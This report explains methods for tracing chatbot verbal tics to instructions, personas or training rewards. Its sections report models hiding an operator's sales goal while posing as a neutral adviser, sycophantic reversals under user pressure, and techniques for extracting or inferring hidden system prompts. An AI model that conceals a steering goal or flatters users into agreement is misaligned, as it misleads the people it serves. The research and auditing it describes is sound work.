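
A search of this kind tests many words at once. Testing 1,000 words at the 5% level will flag about 50 as changed even if none has. Dividing the significance level by 1,000 prevents most of these false alarms, but in the example above it raises the number of responses needed from 480,000 to about 1.5 million. Searching for candidates in one half of the responses and testing only those candidates in the other half requires fewer responses.

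### What Juzek and Ward could say about the cause

After finding their 21 words, Juzek and Ward asked why ChatGPT overused them. They listed several possible causes, including the pretraining text, the fine-tuning examples, the model's architecture, the choice of algorithms, requests for scientific prose, and training on human feedback. OpenAI had not published the details needed to test these directly, so the researchers looked for indirect evidence.

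The pretraining text was the easiest to examine. The words were far rarer in older PubMed abstracts, arXiv abstracts, Wikipedia and a collection of mostly news text than in ChatGPT's abstracts. None of these is known to match OpenAI's training data, but together they make it unlikely that the model was just copying the frequencies it had seen. The words were also not especially common in any variety of English in the International Corpus of English, which counts against a popular theory that "delve" came from annotators who spoke a regional variety, such as Nigerian English. This evidence is weak for a rare word, because the corpus has only about a million words for most varieties. At the 2020 PubMed rate of 0.58 uses per million, a sample that size would contain "delve" less than once on average, and even a variety that used it five times as often would yield only about three uses.

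To examine architecture and algorithms, Juzek and Ward compared the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2. The two share an architecture, but the chat version had gone through fine-tuning and training on human feedback. They measured each version's per-word entropy, which they read as how "surprised" the model is by a text.

| Text | Llama 2 base | Llama 2 chat |
|---|---|---|
| Human abstracts | 1.616 | 1.051 |
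| ChatGPT-3.5 abstracts | 1.633 | 0.886 |

Human abstracts were very slightly more predictable to the base model, whereas ChatGPT's were clearly more predictable to the chat model. This suggests the difference arose after pretraining, but it doesn't separate the effects of fine-tuning from those of human feedback. ChatGPT's abstracts also differ from human ones in many ways besides the 21 words, and the authors acknowledge that any of those differences could have produced the gap.

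They then tested human preferences directly. They recruited 201 people in India through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and showed them pairs of short abstracts of the same paper. ChatGPT-3.5 had written both abstracts, one with at least three of the focal words and the other with none. If people tended to choose the abstract with focal words, annotators with the same taste could have taught the model to use them. Each participant was assigned 20 items, but only five were pairs of this kind. Most of the others were distractors, in which neither abstract had focal words.

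Participants slightly preferred the abstracts without the focal words, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.174). While the materials were being prepared, ChatGPT kept putting "delve" in the first sentence, so the study also analysed the pairs where this happened separately. In those pairs, participants preferred the version without focal words about 58% of the time (p = 0.023). In the remaining pairs, they chose the version with focal words about 52% of the time, which is also compatible with chance (p = 0.651).

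Juzek and Ward called the study inconclusive. They discarded the answers of people who failed attention checks or answered too fast, and more people failed than they expected. This left 607 of a possible 1,005 ratings of the important pairs, or only about 300 in each group after the split. A group of that size can reliably detect a preference of about 58% or more, but confirming one of 52% would take several thousand ratings.

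Yet the study could have missed a preference strong enough to create the habit. By the formulas given earlier, with β = 0.02, winning only 51.7% of comparisons would multiply a word's odds by about 30.

The materials also put the focal words at a disadvantage. Telling ChatGPT to include "surpasses" in an abstract that compares nothing makes the abstract worse, whatever readers think of the word. By 2024 some participants probably also recognised "delve" as a sign of machine writing, as annotators a few years earlier would not have. Juzek and Ward ran another experiment on human preferences in 2025.

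### Habits that follow the model's situation

Comparing personality settings revealed the goblin habit, but other habits depend on how the task is going. The second Vals report covered 200,353 runs on 21 benchmarks, and 14 of the 102 models swore in at least one run. They swore mostly in their reasoning, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, and typically when they were stuck.

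The timing differed between models. Inkling 2 Small never wrote "fuck" in a run of fewer than 100 steps, but did so in 29 of the 370 runs that lasted 500 steps or more, and 95 of the 112 steps with the word came in the second half of a run. MiMo V2.6 Pro wrote it in 35 steps, 24 of them in the first half of a run, usually just after a check had failed. So run length can't be the whole explanation. Vals AI had also cautioned that its longest runs came from particular benchmarks.

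Failure is a better candidate. Of Inkling 2 Small's runs with "fuck" that Vals could grade, 46 of 48 failed, whereas about 36 would have failed at the model's overall rate of about 75%. An article carried by the Hindustan Times gives a similar contrast across models, with a 12% success rate in runs with swearing and 39% overall. Swearing would miss most failures, since 96% of Inkling's failed runs contained none, and Vals therefore said that it "doesn't predict failure". But a run with swearing was still more likely to fail than an average one, perhaps only because hard tasks produce both failures and more steps in which to swear. Comparing the steps just after a failed check with other steps of the same runs would separate the effect of the setback from the difficulty of the task.

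A survey of short chats would have found none of this, because the prompts would never have put the model in the right situation. A count of only the text users see would have missed it too. In the 33 graded runs in which models other than Inkling 2 Small wrote "fuck", the word never appeared in a message. Wu and colleagues recommend separate counts for reasoning, final answers and the commands a model sends to its tools. If outsiders can't read a model's reasoning at length, a count of zero is also weak evidence that the model doesn't use the word.

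Vals AI found that every model that swore came out on or after 16 July 2026, and that the 44 older models never swore in 60,949 runs. For 23 of those older models, Vals had too little reasoning to judge. The other 21 had 38,080 runs, and about 190 of those would have contained a swear word if the models had sworn as often as Kimi K3, a newer model that swore in 0.5% of its runs. Swearing seems to be mostly recent, but the Hindustan Times article quotes a bug report from December 2025 in which Claude, Anthropic's model, swore over a broken coding problem.

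The strongest comparison is between models given the same tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4, a test of command-line work, MiMo V2.6 Pro swore in 19 of 198 runs, and its predecessor, V2.5 Pro, swore in none of 198. This links the swearing to something that changed between the two releases, but not specifically to a reward. Wilton (2026), in *Sweary AI*, reports that Vals attributes the swearing to training on longer agentic tasks, and the Hindustan Times article describes this kind of explanation as a guess. The older models whose reasoning Vals could read never swore, so it would not be enough to say that developers score only the final answer and leave the reasoning free to keep the swearing of the pretraining text.

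## Testing for an instruction or an intended persona

Counting can show that a model overuses a word, but the cause may have nothing to do with rewards. The system prompt may contain an instruction to use it, or the developer may have wanted a character who uses it often. Anyone who can send the model messages can check for both. The check for an instruction should come first, because an unnoticed line in the prompt would distort every test for a persona.

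### Looking for an instruction

If the developer publishes the system prompt, an investigator can read it. Anthropic publishes the prompts of its Claude apps in an archive that goes back to July 2024, and *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) describes it as the only major laboratory to do this for its chat products. xAI has also posted prompts for its chatbot Grok, starting in May 2025. Developers revise prompts while a model is in use, so the investigator needs the version that matches the date of the responses. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic lists one prompt from October 2025 and another from January 2026. *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic does not publish the prompts for Claude Code or Claude Cowork, so a word that turned up only in those products might come from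 a prompt outsiders haven't seen.

Searching the prompt for the word is not enough, because a request for whimsy or a sample answer with one colourful metaphor can change a model's vocabulary without using that word. Products may also add text that isn't in the published prompt, such as a personality setting, notes on earlier chats or descriptions of the model's tools.

An outsider can test whether a word comes from an app's system prompt by sending the same messages to the app and to the API, where a programmer can leave the system prompt empty. If the word is equally common in both, it is unlikely to come from the app's prompt. If it appears only in the app, it may well come from the prompt, but the app and the API may differ in other ways.

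A model may be following a hidden system prompt even when the tester supplies none. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, Willison (2025) describes sending GPT-5 the words "current date" through the API and getting back the right date, which meant that OpenAI was supplying it in text he couldn't see. When he added the system prompt "speak french", he got the same date in French, so his prompt had not replaced the hidden one. Another user, Tommy Hughes, extracted what may be the full text, which sets the model's "desired oververbosity" at 3 on a scale from 1 to 10. Willison could not confirm this, but when he asked GPT-5 about its oververbosity setting, he got the answer "about 3/10". His question contained the term but not the number, so the answer lends the leaked text some support. An instruction to be brief probably cuts decorative metaphors along with other text, so a tic could look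 rarer through the API than it would with no prompt at all.

The app and the API may also run different versions of a model under one name. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) evaluates statistical tests that compare the text two services produce. In simulations, each service continued 25 random snippets of Wikipedia in five languages, and the tests checked whether one model was a compressed, watermarked or further fine-tuned version of the other, or a different model entirely. Such a test works best between two API services, because an app's own system prompt would change its responses even if the underlying model were the same.

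The better-controlled experiment keeps the model fixed and edits the prompt. The command that OpenAI published for running Codex without its goblin ban does this by deleting only the ban, so any consistent change in the output must come from that deletion. Deleting the whole prompt would have changed much more. For example, it would have removed an instruction, quoted in Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*, that requires the tone of the final answer to match "your personality" and may itself encourage playful language. If nobody knows which line matters, the investigator can remove half the lines at a time. In a prompt of 64 lines where one line is responsible, six rounds are enough to find it, though each round needs as many responses as any other comparison of rates.

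Running several models under several prompts shows how much of a behaviour comes from the prompt and how much from the model. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for sales talk instead of vocabulary in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, testing whether a customer-service assistant pushed a product because the business had told it to or because the model already preferred that product. In one scenario, an airline customer who is short of money has to choose between a $150 voucher and a $420 refund. The researchers asked each of 15 models about each scenario 20 times with no business goal in the system prompt, and kept the scenario for that model only if at least 80% of its clear answers favoured the same option. They then told the model to promote the option it had not favoured, so its own preference could not explain a rise in recommendations for that option.

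The nine open models pushed the less favoured option in 13.9% of replies without any goal and in 54.1% with the goal stated in the system prompt. An auditor who saw only the second figure would blame the instruction for some pushes that would have happened anyway. The instruction's effect also varied widely between models. The three Gemini models followed it in 86.5% to 91.4% of replies, while GPT-6.1-sol pushed the option in at most 2.1% of replies under every wording the researchers tried. A suspect prompt that fails to produce a word in a second model could therefore still be the cause, because the second model may be bad at following that kind of instruction. Testing several models reduces this problem.

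### Grok's remarks on South Africa

On Wednesday 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in its replies to users of X, Elon Musk's social network. The South African government strongly denies that any such genocide is taking place. Most of the users had asked about something else, such as how often HBO had changed its name. *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (404 Media, 2025) reports that a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics and got an answer followed by a monologue on attacks on white farmers. Newsday (2025) reported that the computer scientist Jen Golbeck uploaded a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got a reply about South Africa.

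The replies stopped within a few hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. In an explanation posted late on Thursday, xAI wrote that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, "an unauthorized modification was made to the Grok response bot's prompt on X". It said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated the company's policies. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub and to stop employees from changing them without review.

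The evidence available before that statement already favoured an instruction. Golbeck pointed out that chatbots' answers normally vary, whereas Grok's kept making nearly identical points whatever the question, and she concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the response. Her inference is reasonable but not certain, because a model trained hard towards one answer can also repeat itself. The timing is harder to explain by training. A reward changes a model over a long training run, and users see the effects when the company releases the new model. A habit that starts overnight and ends the same day suggests something staff can switch on and off, such as a prompt or a filter, or a quick swap of model versions.

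SpaceDaily also reported that when a user asked Grok why it was obsessed with the subject, it replied that it had been "instructed by my creators at xAI" to address it. This is weak evidence by itself. A model may repeat what is in its system prompt, but it can also produce a plausible reason when a user's question calls for one. GPT-5's answer about its verbosity was more useful because it included a specific number that Willison could compare with the leaked text.

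Outsiders can't run the decisive experiment of restoring the altered prompt to see whether the remarks return. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) notes that xAI never published that version. The instructions on GitHub that Thursday told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media, but they were the repaired version, so reading them would not have revealed the cause.

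xAI's statement makes two separate claims, that a prompt change caused the remarks and that nobody had authorised the change. The timing and the repetition support the first claim and have no bearing on the second. There was a precedent for the first claim as well. In February 2025, someone had instructed Grok to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump, and xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had changed the instructions without asking for confirmation.

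Mother Jones (2026) wrote that OpenAI's explanation of the goblins might remind readers of the Grok case. The two habits looked different from outside, though. Grok gave almost the same answer to everyone for part of a day, while goblins turned up in varied metaphors over several months and releases.

### Inferring a hidden prompt

Outsiders can test whether a chatbot uses a particular system prompt even when the developer doesn't publish its prompt. Levin and colleagues designed a method for this in 2025 to help companies find out whether someone had copied their system prompts. Kröger and Barkett adapted it to detect changes in a chatbot's prompt over time.

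The investigator writes a handful of questions and collects several responses to each from the service being tested. For comparison, they collect the same number of responses from the same model under a known prompt, or from the same service at an earlier date. Software converts each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The investigator averages the embeddings in each group and measures how similar the two averages are.

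Two groups of responses will differ slightly even if they come from the same prompt, so the investigator needs to know how much difference to expect from chance. A program estimates this by shuffling the responses to each question at random between the two groups and recalculating the similarity, many times. If the prompts are the same, it doesn't matter which group a response came from, so the real similarity should be typical of the shuffled ones. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a similarity as low as the real one or lower. If it is below 0.05, the investigator concludes that the prompts differ.

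Kröger and Barkett tested this on pairs of prompts, one neutral and one that gave the model a religious or political slant. As controls, they included pairs with no difference. The last row uses Grok 4's published prompt and a version they edited towards a conservative Christian outlook.

| Experiment | Models | Changes detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious slant | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 | 222 of 231 | 3 of 69 |
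| Belief in a conspiracy theory | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 | 185 of 186 | 2 of 114 |
| Grok 4's real prompt, edited | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

The second row is the most impressive result because those prompts told the model not to mention its belief, and the questions were about politics in general. All 37 detections in the last row concern the same edit to the same prompt, so the perfect score shows that the test reliably detects this one change in a long, realistic prompt, but not how often it would detect others.

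The test is also sensitive to differences that don't matter. Levin and colleagues found that even typing errors in a system prompt can produce a detectable shift. A model update would also trigger it, since the method assumes the model stays the same. Someone who ran the test every week at the 5% level would expect between two and three false alarms a year even if nothing had changed. Failing to find a difference doesn't prove two prompts are identical, especially with few responses.

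An investigator studying a verbal tic can use the method to check whether the prompt changed on the day the word appeared. Counting the word directly is a far more sensitive way to measure the tic itself, because a word in 1.5% of responses would hardly move the average embedding.

Outsiders can sometimes recover part of the hidden text. Nazir, Finlayson and Morris (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, reconstruct prompts from the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens, which a chat app does not display. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, needed only ordinary text. They told eight commercial models to keep a number secret and gave them unrelated tasks. The models refused to reveal the number, but most also avoided it elsewhere, such as when listing random numbers,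 and a program trained on a model's responses could often work out which number was missing. For some models, a more emphatic instruction to protect the number made it easier to identify.

A prompt that forbids a word might make that word unusually absent, even where it would be natural. This is only an extrapolation from the experiment, which used numbers of a known length. Open-ended requests, the kind that would bring out a verbal tic, revealed almost nothing. The technique also needs a specific guess about what the prompt protects, so it could check a suspicion but not produce the wording of an unknown prompt.

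A single conversation is even less informative. Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers to judge from one reply whether an assistant was pushing an option because of a goal in its system prompt or without one. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen push with a goal behind it higher than one without, so random guessing would get 50%. When the prompt did not tell the assistant to hide its goal, the classifiers scored between 93.5% and 98.4%. When the prompt told it to hide the goal and write like a neutral adviser, the score fell to 61.2% on open models and 53.3% on commercial ones. Two people who judged 50 of these replies were right 56% and 66% of the time. Adding examples of hidden goals to the training data raised the score on commercial models to 84.3%, but to create such examples, an outside auditor would have to guess how an operator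 might hide a goal.

A model's replies sometimes reveal wording from its prompt. When Jiang and colleagues added to the prompt that the goal was company policy and had management's approval, the Gemini models told the customer this in 11.4% to 29.2% of replies, compared with fewer than 1% under the other prompts. Phrases that sound like an internal memo are therefore worth searching for.

These results are compatible with Kröger and Barkett's high detection rates. They compared batches of responses against a baseline from the same model, whereas a classifier given one reply has no baseline. Someone who suspects a hidden instruction should therefore collect many responses, including some from before the habit appeared if possible.

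### Looking for an intended persona

If the model keeps using the word without being instructed to, the word may still belong to a character that the developer created on purpose, through a prompt or through training. To test this, the investigator first needs to know what character the developer intended. Launch announcements, published guidelines and persona prompts can all help. Those from before the habit attracted attention are the most useful, because afterwards a company may be tempted to describe an embarrassing habit as accidental or a charming one as deliberate.

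A tester should list the traits in the description that someone could recognise in a response. ChatGPT's Nerdy prompt, for example, gives at least four: enthusiasm for science, playful language, enjoyment of strangeness and a light tone on serious subjects. Only playful language comes close to covering a goblin metaphor.

Next, the investigator checks whether the word comes with the rest of the character. Two readers can rate responses on each trait with the word removed, without knowing which responses contained it. In a hypothetical example, if they rated 70 of 100 responses that had contained the word as playful, and 30 of 100 that had not, the word would seem to be part of a playful way of writing. If the figures were 32 and 30, the word would also be appearing in responses that show no sign of the character, and an intended persona would be a poor explanation.

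A word can pass this test and still be a reward artifact, because a reward for playfulness can raise both together. So the investigator also has to ask whether the persona explains why the model uses this word over others that would fit just as well. Giving the same persona prompt to models from other developers can help answer this. If those models mention wizards, robots and dragons, and only one developer's models keep mentioning goblins, the persona would explain the whimsy, but something else would have to explain the preference for goblins.

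Changing the persona setting is the most direct test. For example, an investigator can ask each of ChatGPT's personalities the same questions on the same day and compare how often the word appears. If the word belongs to one personality, it should be common in that personality's answers and rare in the others'.

The concentration of goblin mentions under the Nerdy setting looks like a persona, but they also became more common under the default setting and in GPT-5.5, which had no Nerdy setting. Nobody at OpenAI described goblins as part of ChatGPT's default character, and the company's attempt to suppress them in Codex is good evidence that it didn't want them there.

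The default persona is harder to test because users can't switch it off. They can use a system prompt to ask for a different style, such as a dry technical one, and see whether the word disappears. If it does, the word may be part of the default character, or it may be an artifact that appears only in chatty contexts. Researchers with access to the model's activations can also measure whether a persona is active, without relying on readers' judgement of style.

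### What each explanation predicts

The table sets out what to expect from each test if a single cause is at work.

| Test | Instruction | Intended persona | Reward artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the published prompt | It asks for the word or topic | It describes a character who might use the word | Nothing in it accounts for the word, or it forbids the word |
| Compare the app with the API | The word appears only in the app | The word appears only in the app if the app's prompt sets the persona | The word appears in both, perhaps at different rates |
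| Remove the system prompt | The word disappears | It disappears if the prompt set the persona and stays if training did | It usually stays, often at a lower rate |
| Give the same prompt to other models | Most of them use the word | They take on the character but choose their own words | They don't share the fondness for the word |
| Check the developer's stated aims | There may be no statement | A stated trait covers the habit | No stated trait covers the habit, or only a vague one does |
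| Look for the rest of the character | The word appears with or without it | The word comes with the other traits | The word also appears without the other traits |
| Change the persona setting | The rate changes only if one setting contains the instruction | The rate follows the setting | The rate follows the setting partly or not at all |
| Check the timing | The habit can start and stop within hours | It starts with a new setting or release | It starts with a release and may grow over later ones |

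Real cases don't always fit one column. Grok's remarks match the instruction column on timing and on the statement xAI eventually made. The published prompt didn't help identify the cause because xAI had already changed it. The goblins match the persona column on the Nerdy prompt and the reward-artifact column on most other points.

### How the tests can mislead

Removing the system prompt and seeing the word disappear does not show that the prompt asked for it, because a model can learn a habit that appears only under the prompt it was trained with. Reading the prompt can help, since an instruction has to be written down somewhere. A better test is to give the prompt to an earlier release of the model, which follows the same sort of instructions but has not been through the new training.

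A rare word may also only seem to disappear, because the sample without the prompt is too small to contain it.

The opposite mistake is to miss a habit because a prompt forbids it. Someone who counted mentions of goblins only in Codex, where a line in the instructions banned them, might have concluded that GPT-5.5 had no such habit. *OpenAI explains why ChatGPT was obsessed with goblins for a while* (Kerns, 2026) described the line as an instruction in GPT-5.5, but it was part of Codex, one product that used the model. Investigators should record the product, the prompt version and the model separately.

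A developer has little reason to forbid pigeons in a coding tool unless the model had been mentioning them, so the ban suggested a habit before OpenAI had explained anything. It made it very unlikely that the model had been instructed to use the words, and unlikely that they were part of an intended persona. It also gave outsiders a list of words to count in other products. But the ban doesn't show where the habit came from, since a developer might also ban a word that the model had picked up from its pretraining text. OpenAI published the command for removing the ban but not how often the words appear with and without it, so the strength of the habit without the ban is unknown.

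Causes can also combine, as the Nerdy prompt and its reward probably did. An investigator can separate their effects by testing two releases, each with and without the prompt.

| | No system prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier release | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Current release | 0.04% | 2% |

In the earlier release, the prompt makes the word five times as common. Without the prompt, the word is four times as common in the current release as in the earlier one. If the prompt and the new training acted independently, the current release would use the word in about 0.2% of responses under the persona prompt (0.01% × 5 × 4). The actual rate is about 2%, ten times higher, so most of the increase depends on both the new training and the prompt. An investigator who tested only the current release (the bottom row) would see a fiftyfold effect of the prompt and might easily conclude that the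 prompt contained an instruction to use the word.

### Weighing the results

No single test is conclusive, so the investigator has to combine several, and Bayes' rule is one way to do this. Each explanation starts with a prior probability. The likelihood of a test result under an explanation is the chance of seeing that result if the explanation is true. Multiplying each explanation's prior by its likelihoods, then rescaling the products to add up to 100%, gives the updated probabilities.

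The likelihoods in this example are invented. The investigator initially considers an instruction, an intended persona and a reward artifact equally probable. The word under investigation still appears without a system prompt, and it fits no trait the developer has described.

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of "persists without a system prompt" | Likelihood of "fits no described trait" | Product of likelihoods | Updated probability |
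|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 1/3 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.5% |
| Intended persona | 1/3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 7.7% |
| Reward artifact | 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 91.8% |

The likelihoods reflect the difficulties above. An instruction gets 0.02 rather than zero because an API may add a hidden prompt, as it seems to with GPT-5. A persona gets 0.3 because it goes away if the developer set it through a prompt but stays if the developer set it through training. A reward artifact gets only 0.6 because a learned habit can depend on its prompt. After the first result alone, the artifact's probability is 65% and the persona's is 33%. Most of the evidence separating them comes from the second result.

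The answer depends less on the priors than one might expect. If the investigator had started with 90% on an instruction and 5% on each of the other two explanations, the probability of an artifact would still end up at about 85%, because both results would be very unlikely under an instruction.

Multiplying the likelihoods is valid only if the test results are independent under each explanation, which is doubtful here. If the cause is an intended persona and the word persists without a prompt, the developer must have trained the persona into the model. Companies publish less about trained-in personas than about personalities users can pick from a menu, so the word is more likely to fit none of the traits the company has described, even though it fits one the company intended. If that likelihood is 0.4 instead of 0.1, the persona's product rises to 0.12 and the artifact's probability falls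 from 92% to 75%.

Nearly identical tests can also lead an investigator to count the same evidence twice. Comparing the app with the API and removing the system prompt both measure what happens without the prompt. If an investigator counted "persists" once for each, the first step would put the probability of an artifact at 80% instead of 65%, with hardly any new information. When two tests could go wrong for the same reason, such as a hidden API prompt, the investigator should treat them as one test or estimate the likelihood of both results together.

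The calculation also assumes that one of the three explanations is true. But the word could instead be common in the pretraining text, in which case it would persist without a system prompt and probably fit no described trait. If the investigator adds this as a fourth explanation, with the same prior as the others and likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.5 (also invented), the probability of an artifact drops to 52% and the pretraining explanation has a probability of 43%. More prompt tests won't separate these two, because in both cases the habit is in the model itself, but a comparison with the base model would help.

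## Finding the training stage and the reward responsible

If a habit, such as overusing a word, persists without a system prompt and fits no intended persona, the investigator still has to find out when the model picked it up. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Counting the word in responses from each checkpoint shows at which stage it became common. The investigator can then check whether the reward signals used at that stage score a response higher because it contains the word.

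### Comparing checkpoints

Developers rarely release the checkpoints between the base model and the finished one, but Tülu 3 is an exception. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) lists four public checkpoints for the 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3. The first is the base model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The other three follow, in order, SFT on about 940,000 examples, direct preference optimization (DPO) on preference pairs, and RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers.

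A jump in a word's rate between the base model and the SFT checkpoint suggests that the example responses caused it, while a jump between SFT and DPO suggests that the preference pairs did. A jump during RLVR would be more surprising, since a program that checks a maths answer ignores style, but it could happen if the responses that reach the right answer also tend to contain the word.

Trained models usually write longer answers than base models, so a word's count per answer can rise even if their word choice hasn't changed. Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, break an expression's rate per word into three parts. They multiply the share of answers that contain the expression by its average number of uses in those answers, then divide by the average length of all answers. In an invented example, 2% of answers from the SFT checkpoint contain a word once, and the answers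 average 200 words. After DPO, 4% contain it once, and the answers average 400 words. The share of answers with the word has doubled, but both checkpoints use it once per 10,000 words.

### Llama before and after post-training

For Llama 3.2, Meta released the base model and a finished "Instruct" model but no checkpoints between them. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared the 3-billion-parameter versions. They sampled 10,000 PubMed abstracts from 2020, dropped those with fewer than 40 words and cut the remaining 9,853 in half. Each model continued every first half, so the base model didn't have to answer questions. GPT-4o then removed repetitions and stray comments, leaving 2.3 million words from the base model and 2.2 million from Instruct. Software reduced each word to its dictionary form, so "delve" and "delves" counted as one word.

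| Word | Base, uses per million words | Instruct, uses per million words | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 | 8,343% |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 | 3,194% |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 | 2,829% |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 | 2,591% |

The percentages look more precise than they are. In a corpus of this size, 0.6 uses per million is only one or two uses, so a single extra "nuanced" from the base model would have cut the increase sharply. Several of the abstracts were about radar, and Instruct stayed on topic where the base model did not, so its use of "radar" probably isn't a habit.

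The evidence for the list as a whole is stronger. Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of them significantly more often than the human authors did in the real second halves. The list included 28 of 32 words that earlier studies had identified as overused.

Juzek and Ward think that learning from human feedback, which for Llama 3 meant DPO, is the most plausible cause. Instruct also went through instruction tuning and training for tool use and safety, but they argue that none of these is known to make a model overuse words. Other evidence makes this doubtful. Peng and colleagues found that both SFT and preference optimization tend to raise the frequency of the expression they studied in open models. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) found that SFT data gave Tülu 3 models habits of their own, which generally persisted through DPO and RLVR. Some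 grew and some shrank, and the researchers found no simple way to predict which. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints can't separate the effects of these stages.

### Emulating human feedback

Juzek and Ward then tested whether people prefer text with the words on their list. GPT-4o reduced 50 abstracts to keywords, and Llama Instruct wrote 500 new abstracts from each set of keywords. They kept the 8,710 abstracts that had 90 to 110 words and contained none of the 21 words from their earlier study, since participants might recognise "delve" as a sign of machine writing. Each abstract's score rose with every listed word it contained, and rose more for words with a larger increase between Base and Instruct. For 30 of the original abstracts, they paired a high-scoring version with a low-scoring one of about the same length.

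They recruited 400 people, 90% in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia, because AI companies often hire annotators in the Global South. They asked each person to judge 20 of these pairs. After checks for attention and speed, 4,039 of a possible 8,000 ratings remained.

Participants chose the version with more of the listed words 52.4% of the time. If all ratings were independent, chance would produce a split at least this uneven only about 0.2% of the time, but ratings by the same person or of the same pair resemble each other. The study's regression, which allows for this, gave the same 52.4% with a z-score of 33.2. That z-score tests whether the preference differs from 0%, but the relevant comparison is with 50%. Dividing 52.4 by 33.2 gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the 95% interval is 49.3% to 55.5%. The evidence for a preference is therefore suggestive, and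 weaker than the paper's "highly significant".

Even a preference this slight could matter. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 52.4% win rate corresponds to a score gap of 0.096. At the optimum, that gap would multiply the odds of the wordier version by 2.6 with a β of 0.1, and by about 120 with a β of 0.02. The gap covers all the listed words together, so the effect on any one of them would be smaller.

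Participants chose the high-scoring version 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", and 54.5% of the time when it didn't. Juzek and Ward had not planned this comparison, but the result resembles their earlier one for "delve". People may now associate both words with chatbots.

The two versions in each pair were also separate pieces of writing, so anything that tends to accompany the listed words, such as a particular sentence pattern, could have influenced the choice. Juzek and Ward saw no such pattern when they read the pairs, but they could not rule one out.

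### Sycophancy in OLMo 3 and Tülu 3

One training stage can determine how often a model shows a habit, while another determines which situations bring it out. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) found this for sycophancy by tracking 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining, across 30 training histories. The models include OLMo 3, an open family with many public checkpoints, and Tülu 3.

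Each trial begins with a short account of something a person did. In one, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The user asks whether the action was wrong or acceptable. The researchers write the model's first verdict so that every checkpoint starts from the same position, and they run each account once with each verdict. The user then either pushes back or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict. The researchers write the conversation as plain text, with the speakers labelled "User" and "Assistant", so that they can test base models too.

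Huang and Cai measure how much more likely the model is to abandon its first verdict after the user states the opposite opinion than after a neutral remark. The neutral remark is an essential control because, at the end of OLMo 3 7B's first pretraining stage, the model had a 46% chance of changing its verdict even without pressure.

In OLMo 3 7B, this measure rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps late in pretraining, when the developers began to include data with instructions. It was 0.54 in the base model. Later training changed it by about 0.15 or less, lowering it in the Instruct version and raising it in Think, the version trained to reason at length. In Apertus 8B, an open Swiss model, the measure stayed low until SFT, which raised it from 0.10 to 0.27. Across 29 of the training histories, the measure rose or fell by a median of 0.11 between the base model and the released one. So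 in most of these models, rewards for agreement did not create sycophancy, although people often blame preference training for it.

The researchers also asked when in training it became settled which accounts the model would yield on. For each of the 240 accounts in their bank, they used each earlier checkpoint to predict how strongly the released model would yield. The table gives the share of the prediction error removed by a checkpoint's behaviour under pressure, after accounting for its answers without pressure. A value of 0 means that behaviour adds nothing, and 1 means the prediction is perfect.

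| Checkpoint used for the prediction | OLMo 3 7B Instruct | OLMo 3 7B Think |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Best model trained by another route from the same base | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| The model's own SFT checkpoint | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| The model's own DPO checkpoint | 0.92 | 0.91 |

The base model yielded readily, but mostly on different accounts from the released models. SFT and DPO determined most of the final pattern. The result was similar for Tülu 3 8B: its own DPO checkpoint removed 85% of the error, while a related model trained from the same Llama base removed 19%. Two other models from that base differed widely on the peanut account, where the opposing opinion raised Hermes 3's chance of changing its verdict from 12% to 94% and that of Meta's own Instruct model from 49% to 60%.

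These trials tested sycophancy, not a verbal tic, and forced a choice between two verdicts, so the same split may not hold for a word. The split is still a good reason to record a word's rate at each checkpoint by type of prompt as well as overall. A word could be equally common before and after DPO even if its use had shifted from fantasy games, where it belongs, to answers about tax.

Investigators also need to know which checkpoint each model was trained from. OLMo 3's Instruct models started from the Think models' SFT checkpoint, so someone who assumed they began with the base model would attribute some of the Think training to the Instruct recipe. Huang and Cai caution that their comparison can show the stage at which a change occurred but not what caused it, because the data, method and duration of training all change between stages.

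### Scoring a response with and without the word

Once investigators suspect a training stage, they can run its reward signals on saved responses. The easiest check is to compare the average scores of responses with and without the word. OpenAI's audit compared responses to the same task and found that those mentioning creatures scored higher in 76.2% of datasets, but two responses to the same task can still differ in many ways besides the word.

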